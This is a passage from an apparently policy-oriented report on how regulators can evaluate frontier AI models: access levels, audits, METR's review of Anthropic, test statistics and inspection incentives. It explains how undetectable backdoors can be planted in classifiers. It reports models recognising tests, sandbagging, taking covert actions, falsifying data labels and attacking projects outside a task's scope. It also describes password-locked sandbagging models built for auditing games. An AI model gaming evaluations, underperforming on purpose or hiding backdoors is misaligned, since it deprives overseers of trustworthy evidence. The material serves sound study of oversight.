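Casper and colleagues are more interested in what a classifier's failure could show. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users' opinions. A tester with an endpoint can only collect conversations and check whether the answers change with the user's politics. If a classifier with access to the model's internal activity couldn't tell whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander to users' politics, because it would have no information to base the pandering on. This inference depends on the classifier being able to find the information if it were there, which is hard to establish.

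This weakness affects most of interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts and explain how they interact. Lindsey, writing for the team in December 2026, says that over the past year it has moved towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Its tools for translating internal activity into text now support some of Anthropic's monitoring of its models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains that the team stopped aiming for complete understanding and chose methods that researchers can test on today's models.

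Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more important to look inside them, but the people with the best tools for this aren't yet willing to rely on those tools. An official who hears that evaluators "examined the weights" should ask what they did with them. Retraining the model and testing it again produces a familiar kind of evidence, but a search of its internal activity that found nothing might mean very little.

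Evaluators can do this work without a copy of the weights, which developers worry they would leak. They can run almost any process on a model that stays on the developer's servers, provided the developer builds an interface for it. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. The interface is difficult to design because some combinations of internal numbers could let a user reconstruct the weights. Another option is to bring evaluators to a secure room on the developer's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry secrets to a competitor, since AI companies often hire each other's researchers.

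### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even full access to the weights does not guarantee that a regulator can find a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could sell customers a way to change a few digits of their application so that the model always approves it, and the bank could not discover this by testing the model.

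They proved two main results, one for endpoint access and one for weight access, and the assumptions are quite different.

The endpoint result applies to any method of training a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and nearly all of modern cryptography depends on them. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest and, if it is, sets the output to whatever the trainer wants. Nobody can forge a signature without the trainer's secret key, so a tester will never produce one by experimenting, and the model will behave normally on every input the tester tries.

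The proof concerns classifiers, but the same trick should work on a chatbot. A dishonest developer could make a model that refuses to help with hacking unless the request carries the right signature. The government team could query the model for years without discovering the exception.

Access to the weights does help against this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the component that checks signatures, so an inspector might well recognise it in the weights. The inspector still couldn't trigger the backdoor without the key, but would have good reason to ask the developer what the component was for.

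Their second result covers inspectors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. The main version concerns small networks trained with a method called random Fourier features. Such a network takes an input x and answers yes or no according to the sign of

w₁·cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂·cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + … + wₘ·cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)).

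The trainer picks the vectors g and the shifts b at random, and training adjusts only the weights w. To plant the backdoor, the trainer changes only how the g's are picked. They still look like ordinary random vectors, but there is a secret vector k for which every product g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to the input shifts each cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of every term and turns a "no" into a "yes".

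To detect the backdoor, an inspector would have to distinguish these vectors from truly random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient method can do this if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. A method is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some power of the model's size. An inspector with unlimited computing time could find the backdoor, but could also break the newer encryption standards meant to survive quantum computers, which rely on lattice problems of the same kind.

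The theorem doesn't show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in a frontier model. Goldwasser and colleagues have a version for another simple type of network, but it also has only one hidden layer and rests on a different hardness assumption. A frontier model has many layers, and training changes all of them over a huge number of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random numbers would survive such training.

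It does rule out a general-purpose scanner that could clear any network of backdoors, assuming that the cryptography holds. The better defence is to control how the model is trained. If the inspector supplies the random numbers, or the trainer can prove that they came from an honest source, the trainer can't plant this particular backdoor. Checking the numbers afterwards isn't enough, because numbers chosen to plant a backdoor look random too. Adding noise to every input can also disrupt a trigger, but the defender has to know roughly how large the trigger is, and a trainer who knows about the noise can use a larger one.

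Deliberate sabotage by the developer is a fairly remote concern for a regulator worried about amateur hackers. Sabotage becomes more pressing if an employee, a foreign government or another AI model may have interfered with the training. In those cases, a careful account of how the company trained the model could be more useful than the finished weights.

### What the company's records add

Records include training data, methods, internal test results, logs and interviews with staff. They can change how the team interprets a test score it already has. Suppose the training data contains published solutions for fifteen of the twenty-two flaws that the model exploited. The score then overstates how well the model would do on a network that nobody has written about. Or suppose the company's own testers, using better tools, got the same model to exploit thirty-five. The government's twenty-two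 was then an underestimate, and the team could not have learned that by studying the practice network.

Auditors can also use the company's records to decide where to look. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors who have read the company's internal evaluations can concentrate on what those evaluations left out. If the company says it fixed a problem, auditors can compare the versions before and after the fix and study the data used to make it. They can also learn from documents whether the company took shortcuts, or how it responded when a test went badly.

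The company's records also make weight access more useful. Fine-tuning a large model takes code and settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months refining. An outside team with only the weights might spend most of a thirty-day window recreating them, and then mistake the effects of its own poor training for a limit on the model's ability.

The drawback of the records is that the company wrote them. Evaluators can check some of them against the model, but a test result that nobody wrote down won't be in the files, and an employee may not mention it in an interview.

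Miles Brundage and colleagues propose turning these differences into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit's readers still have to take on trust. Brundage leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, and several of his co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some interest in seeing more of them.

| Level | What the audit involves | Can anyone do it yet? |
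|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at risks across the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and wider coverage of the company's systems and processes | No |
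| AAL-4 | Continuous verification that can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

On this scale, giving an evaluator the weights doesn't by itself make an audit much stronger. A team could have complete access to one model and still know nothing about a more capable one that the company uses internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. But they say each audit's access should be in proportion to its scope and the level of assurance it is meant to provide.

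Even people who want more audits say that the best ones possible today can't rule out that the company is deceiving the auditor about something important. A regulator can reduce that risk by punishing false answers, as the European Commission can, but the audit itself won't remove it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of what records can add, because METR reviewed the company's risk reports with several levels of access.

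In May, METR published a review of the section of Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate AI research. Anthropic had based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the detail of its questions. METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which Anthropic had shared with it during other work. A careful reader could have made much of the criticism without seeing the raw data, because the problem was in the reasoning.

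Another review, published in October, examined what Anthropic's August report said about models acting against their instructions in high-stakes settings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report, and they call the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't redact anything.

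METR had far more information when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, including measurements from training, the computing power spent on each kind of training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one.

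METR could not have answered its question through any endpoint, because it was asking how fast a series of models was improving, and some of those models were unreleased. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and an otherwise constant rate of progress. That interpretation is hard to defend once the internal models are included.

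METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

The records also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public in August with what it had written privately. The public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report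 that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own safety policy sets the threshold at two. As Cotra (2026) summarises the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is automating the research. The public sentence wasn't exactly false, since it was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it left out that the company thought it might already have crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but judged that the report had understated the acceleration and that the company had plausibly already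 crossed its early-warning threshold.

The evidence for that judgement was in a document the company had already written. An outsider with only the public report couldn't have reached the same judgement, and a better endpoint or the weights of any one model wouldn't have helped.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

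The evidence that remains public is much less conclusive than METR's verdict. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that progress on this index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, notes that METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit were among the parts removed.

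METR says that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of ambiguous evidence they can't examine.

Anthropic has since promised better terms. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in mid-October, that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders could understand its systems nearly as well as it does. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models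 are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the acceleration study, which had begun in August, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

A regulator doesn't have to settle for the redacted evidence that the public sees. Mowshowitz accepts that some redactions were needed to get a report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary. The European Commission could probably request many of the same documents under the AI Act. Anthropic made the redactions because competitors might learn from the evidence, which is a good reason not to publish it but a poor reason to withhold it from officials bound to secrecy.

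## How much a clean test result should change a regulator's estimate

If evaluators get all the access they asked for, test a model for a month and find nothing dangerous, the regulator should worry less. How much less depends mainly on how often the same test would catch a dangerous model, a figure that published results rarely include.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that a model is unsafe once it has passed:

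P(unsafe | pass) = P(pass | unsafe) × P(unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

The last term, P(pass), covers safe and unsafe models together.

In an illustrative case, a regulator puts the chance that a model is unsafe at 20% before the test. Safe models pass 95% of the time, and the test catches 50% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be unsafe and 100 of those would pass, along with 760 of the 800 safe ones. So 100 of the 860 models that pass would be unsafe, and the risk after a pass is about 12%. If the test catches 90% of unsafe models, only 20 of them pass, and the risk after a pass falls to about 3%. If it catches only 5%, safe and unsafe models fail at the same rate, so a pass leaves the regulator's estimate at 20%.

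False alarms matter much less here, since the 12% would fall only to 11% if every safe model passed. The starting estimate matters a lot. A regulator who began at 2% would end at about 1% with the test that catches half, so two officials who disagreed before the test will still disagree after it.

A second pass helps only if the second test can catch what the first one missed. Passing two independent tests that each catch half of dangerous models would bring the risk down to between 6% and 7%. But if both teams lack the same hacking tool, they will tend to miss the same models, and the second pass will lower the risk very little.

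To estimate the catch rate, evaluators need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous capability. The government team could take an older model that can exploit thirty of the forty flaws in its practice network, train it to refuse, and see how often a second group of testers discovers the skill. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability. Even a measured rate could be too high if the new model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

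### The rule of three

For many harms, the regulator wants to know how often a model fails. Suppose it fails independently in each trial with probability p. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time, set

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

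p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, which medical researchers use when nobody in a trial has a bad reaction, 3,000 clean trials put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that bound still allows 100,000 failures a day. The model may never fail, but the test can't distinguish that from a failure rate near the bound. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take about 300 million clean trials.

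The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model completes a test with no failures, at different true failure rates. AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest set Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
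| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these figures partly to defend benchmarks. A clean run on AdvBench is good evidence against a failure that occurs once in 100 requests, but almost no evidence against one that occurs once in 100,000, which might still be far too often for the worst harms.

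The trials also have to be independent, but benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates. Suppose the 3,000 prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within a family. The standard statistical correction counts them as roughly 880 independent prompts, which raises the bound to about 340,000 failures a day. Kaur adds that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each responding to the model's last answer, has run only one trial.

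### When the test inputs differ from real ones

Even when trials are independent, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only for the kind of input the testers sampled. A model could pass 3,000 trials in English and still fail every time in Zulu.

Even rewording a request in the same language can change the result. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had another AI model reword about 300 harmful requests without trying to trick the models being tested. When they asked Microsoft's Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer at about one in a million. For the most effective of 25 rewordings, which asked how xenophobic beliefs can be "most potently spread", the estimate was about one in five. They also found that asking once is a poor test. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful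 answers to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. These are small open models, well behind the current frontier, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models.

The average failure rate is nearly irrelevant against an adversary. Suppose one phrasing in ten million gets past the safeguards. A random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can search for it deliberately, then use it every day and post it online. The bound assumed that testers and users draw their inputs from the same pool, which is false once somebody is looking for the inputs that work.

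Developers can test a model on conversations much closer to those it will have in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method tried at OpenAI, in which researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply and had the new model write another. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed appreciably, this predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts of actual rates were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, and in the worst case the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues also warn that a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

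An outside evaluator usually lacks the private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with about 100,000 chats that volunteers had made public in 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within roughly a factor of three of the real rates. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of failure most closely tied to agents, which use tools and work through long tasks, than for the rest. This limitation is serious because agents can do more damage than chatbots. Old conversations may also contain no requests like the ones people will make of a new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model built for long tasks ran into new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and that the company paused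 access.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

If nobody can run 300 million trials, perhaps a few hundred can show where the failures are heading. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, started from the fact that some refusals are more secure than others. A model that refuses 1,000 requests for a recipe might have a one-in-a-billion chance of answering most of them and a one-in-a-million chance of answering the worst. They measured that chance, p, for each request and converted it into a score:

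ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as floods, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of requests.

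In practice, the exponent shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests succeeds once in 10⁸ attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10⁶. The exponent has dropped by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Two more drops of a quarter take it to about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 requests should succeed about once in 2,400 attempts, even though the model refused every request in the test.

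The researchers tried this on Claude models from 2024, using machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the chance for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. However, the forecasts were off by about fiftyfold on average (1.7 orders of magnitude). If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over a thousand on average. Most of the chances were so small that even these errors made little absolute difference.

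Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their larger sets were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, that both came from the same source, and that the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies. They also mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence of instructions, though it could give the same help in many other words.

Angell and colleagues dealt with that last problem. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected for the alteration mathematically. This let them estimate the chance of any harmful answer with a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. They then used extreme value theory to predict the worst case among requests they had held back, and it predicted well. The test was fairly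 easy, because the held-back set was only about twice as large as the set they predicted from, and both came from the same 309 original requests.

The most damaging criticism comes from Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the forecasting method to real user prompts labelled "toxic" and measured the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. The straight-line forecast fails if the highest scores curve upwards, or if real use includes a rare kind of request that was absent from the small test. In the second case no forecaster can do well, because the common requests may contain no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst cases are easier to forecast, which worked on small models. A regulator would want to check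 such a model with measurements that the developer hadn't trained it on.

Other methods have their own biases. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied outputs that very small models produce with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and estimated the probability as exactly zero, while another method tended to overestimate it. Overestimating is probably the better error when the risk is catastrophic. A regulator could reasonably use any of these forecasts to decide where to test harder, but a low forecast is a weak reason to stop testing.

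### Finding a danger and failing to find one

In the earlier illustration, a pass on the test that catches half of unsafe models lowers the estimated risk that the model is unsafe from 20% to 12%, while a fail raises it to 71%. A fail raises the estimate further if the testers can repeat the break-in, since a false alarm is unlikely to produce a working one twice.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower but not upper bounds on what a model can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. UK AISI, the British testing institute, considers the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify a system as safe.

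*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes Righetti's argument for the opposite asymmetry, that a model which can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, while one which can is not necessarily dangerous. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. Which view applies depends on how hard the test is compared with the real crime. A biology quiz is much easier, so a poor score is reassuring and a good one proves little. Breaking into a realistic network is close to the crime itself, so a model's success is alarming, but its failure is only weak evidence of safety. Righetti's argument also depends on testers eliciting the model's abilities well.

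*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) suggests treating each score as a lower bound and keeping a safety margin above it. This is sensible, but someone has to choose the margin. The hypothetical government team found three exploitable flaws through the public endpoint and thirty-one after retraining the model, so a margin of even triple the first score would have been far too small.

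### Whether inspection deters

Supporters of access can accept this and still argue that inspection also deters developers from submitting unsafe models. Deterrence would lower the regulator's starting estimate, because fewer unsafe models would reach the test. If that estimate fell from 20% to 10%, a pass on the test that catches half of unsafe models would leave a risk of between 5% and 6%.

Economists study this with inspection games. In the simplest version, a developer that cares only about money complies when

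inspection probability × detection probability × penalty > gain from cutting corners.

Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million, and skipping some safety work would gain it €200 million by getting a model out sooner. If the regulator inspects 40% of models and detects the shortcut in half of those inspections, the expected fine is 0.4 × 0.5 × €600 million, or €120 million, which is less than the developer would gain. With a detection rate of 90%, the expected fine is €216 million, and the developer does better to comply. The deterrence argument therefore also depends on how often the tests detect problems. A much larger fine could make up for a low detection rate, within whatever limit the law sets.

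*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds another loss to the penalty. For an AI developer, that loss might be customers who leave after a scandal. The paper gives the example of an auditor who checks eight of a company's twenty controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time. A given fault has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. A frontier developer may have replaced the model before the second audit, so the first one matters more.

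Raising the fine can also fail to reduce cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this "paradox of penalties", which arises when inspections are costly and the inspector chooses how often to make them. A heavier fine lets the inspector deter cheating with fewer inspections, so it makes fewer, and in equilibrium developers cheat as often as before. Researchers disagree about how far this holds when the same parties meet repeatedly. A regulator can avoid the problem by committing to a fixed rate of inspection.

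A voluntary scheme sets the penalty in the formula to zero, which makes the left-hand side zero too. A developer with anything to gain will then cut corners, even if testers examine every model and never miss a fault. Britain's institute began on roughly these terms. The trade association techUK (2024) noted that the institute would publish only selected results and that developers would decide whether to release their models.

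The formula is too harsh in some respects. A developer can lose customers or a government contract over a bad result, though only if those buyers hear about it. Some developers would also fix a serious flaw without any threat, and the test helps them find it. Anthropic held back Mythos, and OpenAI paused its long-running model, though neither faced a fine. But a developer in a voluntary scheme can also decline the test, and it has most reason to decline when it expects to do badly. Unless officials have some other reason to trust the developer, they shouldn't lower their starting estimate just because a voluntary scheme exists.

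## Models that recognise tests or hold back on them

A test can reveal that a model is dangerous only if the model acts in the test roughly as it would with real users. It might act differently because it recognises the test and behaves better than usual, because it underperforms on purpose, or because its developer trained it to look safe under test conditions.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, mostly affects tests of behaviour. Suppose the government team runs 3,000 trials to see whether the model ever exceeds its instructions, and it never does. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of them, only about 300 trials show how it acts when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound rises to about 1 in 100. The team can't discard the other 2,700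 trials, because it doesn't know which they are.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, affects tests of capability. If a model exploits twenty-two of the forty flaws in the practice network but could have exploited thirty-five, the regulator may accept weaker safeguards than the model needs. A high score is much more reliable, because a model can't easily fake a working break-in.

A dishonest developer is harder to deal with, because it also chooses which version to submit and writes its documentation. More tests of the same kind would only make the regulator more confident in a wrong answer.

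A model can also look safe under test without anyone intending it. Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour on practice tasks, and a model may learn to behave well mainly on tasks that resemble them. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, lists its findings on a page titled *Scheming research*. A July 2026 paper listed there found that the reinforcement learning developers use in production makes models more inclined to do whatever they believe their grader rewards.

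### How well models recognise tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models which were tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83, while a simple human baseline reached 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents using tools, scoring up to 0.95.

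*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 new transcripts. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's earlier models. Because the transcripts differ from Needham's, we can't conclude from these scores that models have almost caught up with people.

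Li and colleagues also found that the measurement is fragile. When they compared only real conversations, every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. A set of questions that revealed one model's ability could leave another scoring near chance, so a low score may only mean that the researchers asked the wrong questions.

Both studies asked the models directly whether they were being tested. A model might answer correctly when asked but never consider the question during an ordinary test, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted. This bound assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

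A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reviews earlier work in which only five of twenty-five models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they thought they were being observed. In another study it reviews, models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote about being tested.

The best evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour is an experiment on OpenAI's o3, described in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026). Researchers edited the model's written reasoning and let it continue. When they removed its thoughts about being tested, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%, which suggests the unedited test had understated the rate by nearly half. The rate fell from 24.5% to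 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts into reasoning that had none.

The effect was only partial, though. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that covers the experiment, that he doesn't fully know why. The model may have been weighing several goals at once, or it may still have recognised the test after the researchers deleted the words. Some models respond strongly to a suspected test and others barely respond, so a regulator would have to measure the effect for each model.

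### What evaluators reported in 2026

The evaluator Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. It received an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to the system card, which *igor ivanov s shortform* quotes, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model wrote so often about being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic released the model on 5 February.

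Apollo could truthfully have reported that it had found nothing egregious, but many readers would have taken that as a pass. By declining, it told them that the test could not support a pass. This is more useful to a regulator than a clean result with a caveat in the appendix.

The problem had become worse by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo had three days with a near-final version of the model and could see its reasoning for two of them. Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at its highest. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the model showed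 so much awareness of being evaluated and the testing time was so short.

Models can also behave worse because they suspect a test. Britain's AI Security Institute put Astra in a simulated hacking challenge that seemed to give it internet access by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked open-source projects outside the scope of the task. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted real mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. A regulator should therefore be slow to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a test.

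Models probably recognise tests more often than their written reasoning shows. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned this awareness in only 0.8%. An evaluator who discards every transcript that mentions a test would still keep most of those with signs of awareness.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of transcripts from its automated behavioural audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The objection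 is fair, because the 43% could reflect a serious failing or many trivial changes, and a regulator would respond to those very differently.

These findings matter more as models improve. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that once models reach the top scores on capability tests, whether a model would use a dangerous ability matters as much as whether it has one. Regulators will then depend more on tests of behaviour, the kind that a model's awareness of being tested distorts most.

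### Hunting for deliberate underperformance

Evaluators have already seen models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, in tests. Apollo Research found evidence that a pre-release version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 underperformed strategically. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did worse to avoid having abilities removed, which would have interfered with a longer-term goal. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, could do so without being detected by monitors built to look for it. This does not show that Astra tends to sandbag without being told to.

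The difficulty in judging detection methods is that nobody knows how many real sandbaggers they miss. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners got around this by making some. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set two teams of three or four people against each other. (Their lead author is Jordan Taylor, not the Jake Taylor who helped to set up the American testing effort.)

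The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging. The red team trained two of the models to do worse on certain tasks unless the input contained a password, which let the researchers confirm that the hidden ability was still there. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits to confuse the blue team, such as switching languages halfway through a problem. The blue team had the weights and a weaker model that it knew to be honest, but no information about how the red team had trained the five.

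For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could train them. Its judgement of a model counted as correct if it assigned at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a sandbagger, or no more than 50% to an honest model.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate before training | Estimate after training |
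|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
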